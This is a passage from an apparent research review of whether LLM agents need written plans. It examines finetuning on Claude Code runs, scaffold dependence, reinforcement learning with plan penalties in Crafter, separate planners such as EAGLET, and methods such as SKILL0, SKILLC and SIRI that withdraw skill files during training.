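Finetuned models probably still benefit from a written plan. Thangarajah and colleagues also tried self-written plans with two models that other groups had finetuned, and scores rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points under both Claude Code and OpenCode. Including these results, a plan helped in eight of the nine comparisons that used a finetuned model. If plans made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time, though the true probability is higher because the comparisons share tasks and models. Some of the benefit may come from the extra turns of exploration that writing a plan allows. The benefit is also much smaller than the gain finetuning produced on the original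 scaffold.

Training on Claude Code runs helped much less on other scaffolds. Without a plan, the Plan+Exec copy beat the original model by 10.0 points on Claude Code, but by only 1.6 points on OpenCode and 3.8 on mini-swe-agent, and neither of these smaller gains is well established. When both models had a plan, the gains were 7.6 points on Claude Code, 2.0 on OpenCode and 5.2 on mini-swe-agent. The finetuned model also scored high on a newer version of Claude Code, which shows it can cope with the update, but the researchers never ran the original model on that version. They compare the finetuned model's 57.2% there with the original model's 42.8% on the older version, so any improvement in Claude Code itself would count as a benefit of training.

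### What else the model could have learned

PlanOnly has 14,162 examples from 576 runs, or about 25 per run. If GLM-4.7 wrote each plan once, after exploring, nearly all of these examples show it searching and reading code with Claude Code's tools. A model could learn a lot from them about investigating a bug without learning much about planning a repair.

Some of this counts as implicit planning by Thangarajah and colleagues' definition. But they also say that PlanOnly taught the model when to move from exploring to acting. The planning phase contains no code edits, so the model can't have learned when to start editing by directly copying the PlanOnly examples.

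The original model's score of 42.8% may also understate its ability. In *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, Nebius, a cloud-computing company that trains its own coding agents, tested the same 30B model under OpenHands. The model often got the format of its tool calls wrong, so Nebius added a step that repaired them. With that repair and no further training, the model solved 51.9% of 484 tasks, averaged over five runs. If the 16 tasks that Nebius excluded were all counted as failures, its score would be 50.2%.

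That is close to the finetuned copies' scores under Claude Code without a plan. GLM-4.7's successful runs presumably contain thousands of correctly formatted Claude Code tool calls, and imitating them could have removed an obstacle to using abilities the model already had. This would also explain why the benefit was largest on the scaffold used for training. Comparing how often tool calls failed before and after finetuning would be a simple check, but Thangarajah and colleagues don't report those rates. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, so for now this is only a plausible rival explanation.

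Another possibility is that the finetuned model still writes plans. The model isn't asked for one in the no-plan condition, but because it was trained on planning phases, it could write one anyway before it edits the code. If it often does, its high score in this condition shows that it doesn't need to be asked for a plan, and the written plan may be as useful as ever. The trajectories would show whether it writes plans, but the study reports only the share of tasks solved.

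Three missing controls would help to separate these explanations:

- *Execution-only training* would use only the second phase of each run. If it produced the same 10-point gain, the planning examples would not be special.
- *Token-matched training* would give both copies the same amount of text. The Plan+Exec set has two and a half times as many examples as PlanOnly, so the two differ in quantity as well as content.
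- *Degraded-plan training* would keep the form of the runs but make the plans worse. If the gain survived, the quality of the plans could not be its source.

A result from *SERA* (2026) makes the last of these seem especially worth trying. Models trained on unverified coding runs scored about as well on SWE-bench Verified as models trained on verified ones, at every dataset size. This kind of finetuning may mostly teach an agent how to work, and the correctness of the examples may matter little. If so, bad plans might train an agent about as well as good ones.

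Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They chose GLM-4.7 over a frontier model to show that the gains didn't come from copying a frontier model's general ability. But they also describe it as the strongest open model at the time, so the 30B model could still have learned general skills from a stronger model. They accept that the gains reflect planning structure combined with exposure to successful runs on similar tasks, and they leave the three controls to future work. They also note that keeping only successful runs tilts the training set towards easier issues, and that the experiment uses only one model and one benchmark.

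### Dependence on the training scaffold

The case for planning conventions began with a comparison of finetuned models across four scaffolds. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved:

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before finetuning | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
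| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, before finetuning | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

The two original models score 21.0 and 13.6 points higher with their best scaffold than with their worst. For the finetuned models, the gap is between 27.8 and 44.2 points. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that finetuning causes the divergence. In discussing the study's limits, they also use this as their main reply to the concern that scaffolds differ in many ways besides planning.

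The comparison changes when losses are measured relative to each model's OpenHands score. On mini-swe-agent, the original 32B model loses 72% of that score, and the three models finetuned from it lose less: 29% for SWE-Lego, 51% for SERA and 69% for Nex-N1. In the 30B pair, the finetuned model loses more than the original, 59% compared with 44%. A model that solves few tasks on any scaffold can't lose many points, so its small spread is weak evidence that it adapts well. The finetuned models' OpenHands scores were also published by their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other scaffolds themselves.

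At least one of the largest drops is unrelated to planning. SWE-Lego scores 8.4% on OpenCode because OpenCode can't parse SWE-Lego's tool calls, and most of its runs there contain no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 failed completely under Claude Code until the researchers worked around a context-length conflict.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that planning has a large enough effect to explain the rest, because the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans exceeds the drops between scaffolds. That gain is larger than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point drop from OpenHands to Claude Code, but smaller than SERA's 20.8-point drop between the same two scaffolds and the 29.3-point drop of Nebius's model from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent. The gain was also measured on a different model, using plans from a much stronger one.

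Having the affected models write a plan is a more direct test. When Nebius's model wrote its own plan on OpenCode, it recovered 2.2 of the 13.9 points it had lost there. Nex-N1 recovered 1.8 of 24.3 points. Self-written plans therefore do little to repair the drop, even if a mismatch in planning conventions causes most of it. Thangarajah and colleagues could reply that these models had never learned to plan in the new scaffold's style.

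Their own finetuning also made the model's scores depend more on the scaffold. Without a plan, the original model's scores on Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent span 10.6 points, and OpenCode is its best scaffold. After finetuning, they span 13.6 points, and Claude Code is the best. The increase is small enough to be noise, but the hypothesis predicted a decrease.

A gain on an unfamiliar scaffold is poor evidence that a model has learned planning in particular, because ordinary finetuning produces such gains too. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that a model that had only memorised Claude Code's surface conventions would get worse on unfamiliar scaffolds, whereas theirs improved. But Nebius's model, which learned from successful OpenHands runs with no special emphasis on planning, also beat its original model by 19.2 points under Claude Code, 8.2 on OpenCode and 6.4 on mini-swe-agent.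 The sizes of the two models' gains aren't comparable, because Nebius started from a weaker model and used far more data.

The gains from finetuning do depend on the scaffold used in training, whatever the cause. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that training on runs from one scaffold steadily improved performance on that scaffold but transferred only weakly to others. Training on OpenHands runs helped little under SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent runs helped moderately under OpenHands. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 30B model trained by imitation submitted valid work on only 17.7% of machine-learning tasks when moved to a new scaffold, compared with 83.9% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Failing to submit valid work seems more like trouble with the interface than bad planning.

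An agent's conventions may also depend more on the scaffold it is using than on its latest round of training. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an 8B model on runs from four scaffolds at once. Additional reinforcement learning barely changed how often the model searched, edited and tested, but switching scaffolds changed these habits a good deal. Average scores also varied more with the scaffold, from 2.1% on the worst to 9.3% on the best, while the additional training added less than one point.

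Adjusting the scaffold can close some of the gap without training. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built a scaffold that gives each family of models tools suited to it. GPT models tend to edit files with a particular patch command, for instance, and Grok-4.20 works better when viewing and editing are separate tools. With these small adjustments, and without teaching the models any new way of planning, the scaffold matched or beat the published score for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs.

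Strong recent models depend less on the scaffold, at least on tasks they nearly always solve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models under the scaffolds mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, which leaves little room for differences. Scores for Inkling, a weaker model, differed by 7.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 41 under Pi and 45 under each of the other two scaffolds, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32, depending on the scaffold.

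## Does reinforcement learning make agents stop needing written plans?

A model finetuned on another agent's trajectories may write plans only because its training examples contained them. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on results, so an agent could learn to drop plans that don't help. Paglieri and colleagues studied this mainly in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Their agent reads a description of its surroundings, chooses one of 17 actions, and tries to unlock 22 achievements by gathering materials, making tools and fighting off creatures.

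### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues divide the agent's behaviour into three policies, or rules for choosing an output. The decision policy chooses whether to write a new plan, the planning policy writes it, and the acting policy picks the next action. One language model implements all three policies in a single reply, which contains an optional plan followed by one action.

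A new plan is useful to the extent that the agent can expect to do better with it than with the old one. They call this difference the planning advantage:

*A*(*cₜ*) = E[*V*(*cₜ*, *p*)] − *V*(*cₜ*, *pₜ₋₁*)

*V* is the future reward the agent can expect, given its context *c* and a plan. The first term averages over the new plans *p* the model might write, and the second assumes that it keeps the old one. In this framework, the agent should replan only when the advantage is larger than the combined penalties for the tokens the plan uses, the delay while the model writes it, and the instability that comes from changing course.

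Suppose the agent is walking towards some iron and a zombie appears. If it can expect 6 more points of reward with the old plan and 6.5 with a new one, and replanning loses 0.2 points, it should replan. If nothing has changed since the last plan, a new one will be about as good as the old, and replanning will just lose those points. The agent never calculates any of this, so during training it has to learn when to plan from the rewards that follow its choices.

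### How often should an untrained agent plan?

Before any training, Paglieri and colleagues varied how often Llama-3.3-70B planned. In Crafter, it earned 34.3% of the maximum reward when it never planned, 37.9% when it planned every four steps, and 34.9% when it planned at every step. Planning at every step took about 38,800 output tokens, compared with 11,500 when it planned every four steps.

A similar peak appeared in a simpler test, where the agent searches for a target in a network of nodes and sees only the nearby ones. Agents that planned at every step went straight back to the node they had just left more often than the others, which suggests that they kept changing their plans. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

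Paglieri and colleagues call the best range a "Goldilocks" zone and describe it as consistent across models, but their other results fit this pattern less well. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. In the network search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plans or with one every 16 steps, which usually meant a single plan at the start. Gemini also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, but partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its built-in reasoning.

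Other studies also found that frequent replanning is often wasteful, but did not find that it does harm. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that, on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned the whole sequence of tool calls and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, and used fewer tokens. In one setting of *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent that replanned only when its partner did something surprising averaged 2 replans per episode and a reward of 1,533. Three simpler triggers for replanning led to 43 to 169 replans per episode and rewards of 1,480 to 1,510.

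Paglieri and colleagues found that models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan always or never. Untrained models are also poor at choosing what kind of planning to do. When Oota and colleagues let models pick a planning pattern for each task, every combination of model and benchmark had worse results than with the best single pattern.

### Copying actions with and without the plans behind them

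Paglieri and colleagues therefore first trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples. The 70B model played 1,024 games, or parts of games, under 16 different planning prompts, writing a plan every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the 8B model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions, while another learned from the same action sequences with the plans removed.

The copy trained with plans earned 34.3% of the maximum reward in Crafter, compared with 28.6% for the copy trained on actions alone. It also drifted less from the original model. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that plans make the actions easier to predict by explaining them, that the model learns general planning habits, and that ordinary language keeps the model close to what it had already learned.

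The first of these suggestions seems especially plausible, because the 70B model chose its actions with the plans in its context. Removing the plans hides part of the reason for each action. For example, an agent that walks east past useful wood looks erratic unless one knows it was going for iron. The result may therefore show only that actions chosen with a plan are hard to imitate without it, rather than that agents need plans.

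The two copies also differed at test time, since only one wrote plans. A third condition, in which the copy trained with plans had to play without writing any, would have shown how much of the benefit came from training and how much from the plans it wrote during the game. Thangarajah and colleagues' finetuned coding models did very well in that condition.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports a similar benefit for web agents. Models trained to imitate a teacher's plans, thoughts and memory notes as well as its actions did better than models trained to imitate only the actions, including on versions of websites not seen in training. Because the training combined all three kinds of text, this is only indirect evidence about plans.

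### Reinforcement learning with and without plans

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the original 8B model and to both finetuned copies. These are the average rewards in Crafter, as a share of the maximum, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Training | Never plans | Plans when it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.6% (992) | 34.3% (1,870) |
| RL only | 27.4% (505) | 21.0% (10,819) |
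| SFT, then RL | 29.8% (878) | 38.7% (1,714) |

Without SFT, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't and wrote about 21 times as much text. After SFT, the planning agent did much better. It used 85% fewer tokens than the untrained 70B model and scored 38.7%, compared with that model's best of 37.9%, though the difference is too small to mean much.

The gap between the two columns widened from 5.7 points after SFT to 8.9 points after SFT and RL, and the larger gap is roughly two of the 22 achievements. RL added 4.4 points to the planning agent's score and only 1.2 to that of the agent without plans. The gap should have closed if RL had made written plans unnecessary. On this evidence, RL made the agent better at using plans.

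The two agents weren't compared on equal terms, because the planning agent wrote about twice as many tokens and they had different supervised finetuning. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *HiPER*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld for 150 epochs with the same settings and changed only the instructions. One version used ReAct. The other told the model to keep or replace its current subgoal at each turn, write the subgoal down, and then act.

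The effect of written subgoals depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, the standard algorithm that Paglieri and colleagues also used, they raised the success rate from 68.2% to 81.3%, far more than the results varied across three runs. With GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, the success rate went from 71.1% to 69.8%, effectively no change. With GiGPO, it rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, but the 86.7% comes from an earlier paper rather than a matched run.

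Both versions wrote some planning text, since some of ReAct's thoughts look ahead. A subgoal such as "clean the cup" guides several actions but covers only one stage of the task, so it is not a full explicit plan. The experiment mostly compares sticking to a written subgoal with writing a new thought at each turn. Both versions had the same amount of training, though the amount of text may have differed.

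It also shows that SFT isn't always needed before reinforcement learning. The untrained model's success rate was 2.9% with the subgoal instructions and 8.3% with ReAct, but after PPO it did better with the subgoal instructions. The format may explain the difference from Crafter. A subgoal is short, and the model copies it until it switches to a new one, whereas the Crafter agent without SFT wrote thousands of tokens of plans that didn't help. ALFWorld tasks are also much shorter than a game of Crafter.

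Even the agents trained without subgoals behaved as if they had them. Peng and colleagues found that the actions in these agents' successful runs fell into stages, such as finding a cup, cleaning it and putting it away. These stages are planning conventions, not evidence of latent planning, and the agents sometimes left a stage unfinished or repeated an action that had no effect.

### Penalties for writing plans

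The strongest hint that RL can replace written plans comes from an additional experiment by Paglieri and colleagues. They subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for each token spent on planning, so a 50-token plan lowered the reward by 0.05 or 0.25. The agents gradually planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues infer that sufficiently trained agents begin to internalise planning.

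Reinforcement learning may make agents stop needing written plans, but the evidence consists of curves for score, planning frequency and plan length, which would look much the same if any of several other explanations were true.

One possible explanation is that the agent had simply become good at Crafter. Each game has a new map, but the rules and recipes stay the same, so an agent can learn to collect wood when it sees a tree and to build a table when it has enough wood, without representing any later step. This is consistent with Paglieri and colleagues' formula, in which the planning advantage shrinks whenever the agent does better without a new plan, whatever the reason.

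Another possible explanation is that many of the plans had little effect by then, so an agent would lose little by no longer writing them. Paglieri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge the plans of the agent trained with SFT and RL. By its judgment, the agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and abandoned another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The agent neither completed the remaining 39% in time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

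The remaining plans may also have been enough to guide the agents. The penalties made plans rarer and shorter but did not remove them, and the untrained 70B model had already done better with fewer plans. After RL without penalties, the median gap between plans was 14 steps. Each plan stays in the context until the agent writes the next one, so an agent that rarely writes a plan may still have one to follow most of the time.

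Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, found this kind of carry-over in other tasks. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all the written reasoning after a certain turn, and had the model choose the later actions again. Some of the remaining reasoning was enough for only the next action, but some was enough for several turns. The earlier actions also stayed in the context and could have shown where the agent was heading, so the reasoning may not fully explain the result. In either case, the information was in the text and not only in the parameters.

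They then trained agents to skip reasoning at turns where removing it barely lowered the probability of the actions that followed. The table compares these agents with ones that had ordinary SFT and RL:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training: success (reasoning tokens) | Trained to skip: success (reasoning tokens) | Turns without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 74.6% (2,073) | 73.3% (1,403) | 70% |
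| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.0% (2,702) | 53.4% (535) | 56% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 65.3% (3,545) | 65.1% (1,900) | 52% |
| DeepSearch (answering questions by search) | 35.8% (2,163) | 35.0% (822) | 6% |

Paglieri and colleagues saw the same pattern with their penalties, with much less text and almost the same scores. But Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reasoning that is still in the context. There are also limits to how much text an agent can drop. A variant of Cheng and colleagues' method that left out one component used 609 tokens in ScienceWorld with a success rate of 73.0%, but in WebShop it wrote only 124 tokens and success fell to 46.0%.

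Reasoning that disappears from one part of a model's output can also appear in another. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with their separate thinking stage switched off. The 8B model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many phrases such as "wait". The model had moved much of its thinking into the answer. When the researchers took the small part of its internal activity that distinguishes thinking from non-thinking mode and reset it to the original model's values, 75% of the improvement disappeared. An agent in Crafter has less room to move its reasoning this way because its instructions allow only a plan and an action, but counting plan tokens alone can't rule it out.

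How often an agent plans also depends on training details unrelated to skill. Paglieri and colleagues penalise the agent for moving too far from the model it started as. With the weakest penalty they tried (0.05), the agent ended up writing only one plan, at the start of the game. They list the same value for their main RL runs, though this test left out the gradual increase in learning rate that normally steadies early training. Some early attempts to penalise frequent planning also made agents stop planning entirely. A drop in planning is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to plan internally.

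### How to tell these explanations apart

The simplest test would take a single trained agent, stop it from writing plans, and delete all earlier plans from its context. If its reward stayed near 38.7%, it would no longer need the written plans. If its reward fell towards 29.8%, the level of the agent that never had plans, the few plans it still writes would be improving its performance. The agent might also fail just because it had never played without a plan in its context, so a fair test would give it some practice first. Withdrawing the plans gradually during training could also avoid this problem.

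Passing that test would show only that the agent doesn't need written plans. To distinguish internal planning from mastery of a familiar game, one could change Crafter's recipes, describe the new ones in the instructions, and see whether the agent works out a new order of steps without writing it down. Habits learned with the old recipes should fail here. Success would still be indirect evidence of planning inside the network.

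The penalty result and the planning agent's 8.9-point advantage could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Plans may matter most while the agent is learning, by keeping it on one course of action long enough to reach rewards it would otherwise miss. The agent could then need them less once it has learned what to do. The agent trained without plans never had this help, so its low score doesn't show how a planning agent would perform if it stopped writing plans late in training. Alternatively, a few short plans may provide nearly all the benefit. The published results fit both explanations, but only the first would allow finetuning to replace written plans.

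### Following a human's plans

Paglieri and colleagues also replaced the agent's plans with ones a person wrote during the game. The agent trained with both SFT and RL followed these plans more consistently than the original model or the one trained with SFT alone, and made fewer mistakes in combat. With this help it mined a diamond, which the researchers count as completing Crafter, though the person needed about 20 attempts. No agent mined a diamond without human help, even in the best of 100 games.

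One human-written plan was to place a crafting table and then put a furnace close to it. Without human help, an agent had collected iron and tried to make a pickaxe without checking that a furnace was within reach. So the agent could carry out steps that it didn't reliably think of itself. At least in this game, RL had improved its ability to act more than its ability to plan, and a better plan still made a large difference.

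In this demonstration, the person could watch the game and write a new plan whenever something went wrong, so getting the diamond depended on human judgement throughout, not just on one good plan. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that explicit planning remains indispensable for control, even if internalised planning is more efficient. A plan that the agent reliably follows is clearly a convenient way to direct it, but they did not test whether the agent trained without plans could learn to follow human ones.

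### Training a separate planner

If an agent is better at acting than at planning, a different model could write its plans. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLET, a system that works this way. A planner reads the task instruction and writes one overall plan, and a separate executor agent receives both the instruction and the plan. Si, Zhao and colleagues call RL-trained agents without such a planner "implicit" planners, even when those agents write reasoning between actions.

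The researchers trained the planner, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. First, DeepSeek-V3.1 looked at successful trajectories and wrote a plan for each. Two executors then tried every task with and without its plan. Both came from the same 8B model, but only one had already had RL on such tasks. The researchers discarded a plan if either executor did worse with it, and the planner learned to imitate the rest.

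In the second stage, the planner learned by RL while the executors stayed fixed. For each executor, a plan earned

*R* = (1 + α)^(*n* − *m*) if the executor's score improved, and 0 otherwise.

Here *n* is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, *m* is the number it took with the plan, and α was 0.2. If a plan improved the score and cut the run from 12 steps to 10, it earned 1.2², or 1.44. The planner's reward was the sum of these amounts for the two executors, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Under this formula, a plan that saved steps without improving the score earned nothing, so the planner could learn nothing from an executor's runs on a task that executor already solved perfectly.

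The table shows average rewards, out of 100, on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The last column is the share of the missing reward that the plans recovered.

| Executor | No separate plan | With EAGLET's plan | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 39.5 | 59.4 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT (AgentTuning) | 67.3 | 75.0 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after RL (GiGPO) | 82.8 | 87.6 | 28% |
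| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 23% |

The 8B model scored far higher with RL and no separate plan (82.8) than with a plan and no RL (59.4). In that limited sense, RL more than replaced the plan. But plans still helped after RL. Their benefit fell from 19.9 points to 4.8 but barely changed as a share of the remaining room for improvement, so the drop doesn't by itself show that RL partly replaced the plan. We would expect a stable share if RL and the plan fixed largely different failures, though an average over three benchmarks can't show which failures those were.

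The plans raised the RL-trained executor's reward by 9.1 points on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks and by 4.4 on familiar ones. There was no such difference on ALFWorld. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) also found that a separately trained "thinker" could help a well-trained agent on tasks outside its training. A separate planner may be most useful where the executor's learned behavior doesn't fit the task, but two studies of text games are weak evidence for a general rule.

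The benefit of EAGLET's plans could come from the planner's knowledge of the tasks. It trained on tasks from the same benchmarks, and its first examples came from a much larger model that had seen successful solutions. A planner without this training would probably help less. The benefit can't come from extra exploration, as it might have with Sonnet's plans for coding agents, because EAGLET's planner writes its plan before the executor has seen anything of the environment. In ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 with no separate plan, 79.5 when it planned for itself, and 84.0 with EAGLET's plan. With plans from an EAGLET planner trained without the RL stage, it scored only 79.6.

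Si and colleagues also say that their method, EAGLET, reduces the training needed by a factor of eight, because the planner needed about 50 rounds of RL and GiGPO needs about 400 to train an executor. But EAGLET uses a GiGPO-trained executor both to filter plans and to reward the planner, so anyone who doesn't already have one would have to run the 400 rounds as well. A round of planner training also isn't the same amount of work as a round of executor training, since both executors have to attempt the task before the planner can receive its reward.

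## Can written guidance be withdrawn during training without losing its benefit?

Paglieri and colleagues penalized planning, but they never completely removed plans from an agent that had learned to use them. In 2026 several groups tested removal with a related kind of text, the skill file. A skill file contains instructions for a class of tasks, and an agent loads it into its context when needed. The groups trained an agent with these files, removed them, and checked whether the agent still performed as well.

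### How a skill file differs from a plan

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used six files of written guidance for ALFWorld. One gives general advice, and the others cover particular kinds of task, such as cleaning or heating an object. The cleaning file gives an explicit plan: find the object, pick it up, clean it at a sink, go to the destination and put it down. Other entries are only rules for a given moment, such as picking up a needed object as soon as it is in view.

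A skill file covers every task of its kind, and usually someone else has written it before the agent sees the task. In this respect it is like the four-phase plan in SWE-agent's instructions, and unlike the plans that EAGLET's planner writes for each task. Lu and colleagues took their skill files from SkillRL, an earlier system that distils them from trajectories.

A skill file should be easier to do without than a plan written for one task. The cleaning procedure is the same for a mug and a pan, so an agent can learn it once. But a plan for repairing a particular bug may contain a diagnosis of that bug, which training on other bugs can't supply. So even if agents can learn to work without skill files, they may still need plans written for the task at hand.

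### SKILL0: a shrinking allowance

SKILL0 withdraws the files during reinforcement learning, in three stages of equal length:

1. The agent starts with all six files in its context.
2. Every ten training steps, the researchers measure how often the agent succeeds at tasks of each file's kind, with and without guidance. They drop files that don't help and rank the rest by how much they do.
3. In the second stage, the agent can keep at most the three most helpful files.
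4. In the last stage it has none.

With *N* files and *S* stages, the maximum number of files in stage *s* is *N*(*S* − *s*)/(*S* − 1), rounded up. For six files and three stages, this gives 6, 3 and 0. Suppose the agent completes 70% of the cleaning tasks with guidance and 55% without. The cleaning file adds 15 percentage points, so it is kept in the second stage if that gain is among the three largest. If the agent heats objects equally well with or without guidance, the heating file is removed even if there is room for it.

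The table compares SKILL0 with AgentOCR, which uses ordinary RL and no files, and with SkillRL, which keeps its files during the test. Search-QA has seven sets of questions that the agent answers using a search engine.

| Benchmark | Model size | AgentOCR (no files) | SKILL0 (files withdrawn) | SkillRL (files kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3B | 78.2% | 87.9% | 82.4% |
| | 7B | 81.2% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
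| Search-QA | 3B | 34.2% | 40.8% | 38.9% |
| | 7B | 40.1% | 44.4% | 47.1% |
| WebShop | 3B | 56.3% | 66.4% | – |
| | 7B | 59.3% | 74.2% | – |

With the 3B model, SKILL0 beat ordinary RL by 9.7 points on ALFWorld, 6.6 on Search-QA and 10.1 on WebShop. It also beat SkillRL at that size, but Lu and colleagues used a simplified version of SkillRL for that comparison. With the 7B model, SKILL0 matched SkillRL on ALFWorld and scored 2.7 points lower on Search-QA.

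Nearly all of the Search-QA gain comes from one collection, Bamboogle, where the 3B model's score rose from 24.0% to 63.7%. On the other six collections, the 3B model gained one point on average and the 7B model lost slightly. SkillRL's 3B agent also did well on Bamboogle (58.1%), so the files' advice probably suits those questions.

Lu and colleagues also trained versions of the 3B agent that differed only in their access to files, which better tests whether withdrawing the files loses their benefit. On ALFWorld, an agent that never had files scored 78.9%. An agent that kept all six files throughout training scored 85.9% when tested with them and 72.6% without them, which was worse than the agent that never had them. The agent whose files were gradually withdrawn scored 87.9% without them, so withdrawal did not lose the files' benefit.

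However, these results were sensitive to the schedule. When the allowance shrank in five stages (6, 4, 2, 1, 0) instead of three, the agent scored only 71.1%, lower than with no files. Testing the files every 20 steps instead of every 10 cut the score from 87.9% to 78.1%. With one figure per setting, it is hard to tell whether the method needs careful tuning or results vary a lot between runs.

In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, another group, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), adapted SKILL0 to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. SKILL0 scored 81.0% on ALFWorld after 19 hours of training, while ordinary RL with GRPO and no files reached 92.0% in under 6 hours. The researchers ran each method only once and moved SKILL0 to different software, so this doesn't refute the original result. But it does suggest that a stronger model may not need the files.

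The test for dropping files may also fail to distinguish a file the agent can't use yet from one it no longer needs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out that a file's measured benefit is close to zero both when the agent has learned its content and when the agent fails with or without it. They found that a published rule based on this benefit, applied with one task per file, discarded over half of the files in the second group. In SKILL0's training, the files' benefit was low at first, because the agent hadn't yet learned to use them, then rose and later fell.

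### Training on the difference that guidance makes

SKILL0 uses the difference between guided and unguided performance only to decide which files to keep. When it updates the model, a success that depended on a file counts as much as any other. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) changes this by having the agent attempt each task several times in the same round, sometimes with the file and sometimes without it.

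Each attempt first receives an ordinary RL score, and SKILLC then adds 0.4 times a second score:

(*R* − *μ*)/*σ* − *C* for an attempt with the file, and (*R* − *μ*)/*σ* + *C* for one without.

*R* is the attempt's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its own group, guided or unguided. *C* grows with the guided group's lead over the unguided group and is zero if the guided group has no lead.

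Suppose three of four guided attempts succeed, but only one of four unguided attempts does. The means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both standard deviations are about 0.433. If *C* is 0.5, each guided success gets a second score of 0.08 and the unguided success gets 2.23. Training therefore favours what the agent did when it succeeded without the file. As the agent improves without the file, the gap between the two success rates closes and *C* falls to zero.

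Averaged over five runs with a 7B model, SKILLC scored 90.6% on ALFWorld and 74.0% on WebShop, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for SKILL0. Without the paired attempts, its ALFWorld score was 87.3%. The improvement was uneven, as success at moving two objects rose from 55.5% to 88.9% but success at moving one fell from 100% to 88.5%. Lin and colleagues explain that when an agent already does well at a task, the difference between guided and unguided attempts is a weak signal, so the method may withdraw the file too early.

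In *SIRI*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) are more selective about what the agent learns from guided runs, and the agent writes its own guidance. After ordinary RL with GiGPO, it summarises its successful runs as short strategies, each with a description of when to use it. Paired attempts with and without guidance then show which strategies help. In the last phase, the model learns to reproduce guided actions without the guidance, but only on tasks where the guided attempts did better on average. It copies only the actions, not the reasoning around them, and gives more weight to actions to which RL assigns credit for the success.

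SIRI raised GiGPO's score from 90.8% to 93.0% on ALFWorld and from 72.8% to 81.3% on WebShop. Before the last phase, the WebShop agent scored 80.5% with its strategies and 71.9% without them. After that phase, it scored 81.3% without them. The agent therefore kept the benefit without the strategies, although the last phase also included more RL, which may account for some of the recovery.

The next table compares these results with those of agents that never had guidance and agents that kept it. All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SIRI's scores come from He and colleagues. The other scores come from Lin and colleagues, whose figures for SKILL0 are a few points below those Lu and colleagues reported. D2Skill and Skill1 are two more systems that keep their skills.

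| Method | Guidance during the test | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No, never had any | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | No, never had any | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SKILL0 | No, withdrawn | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| SKILLC | No, withdrawn | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| SIRI | No, withdrawn | 93.0% | 81.3% |
| SkillRL | Yes | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| D2Skill | Yes | 90.6% | 80.5% |
| Skill1 | Yes | 97.5% | 82.9% |

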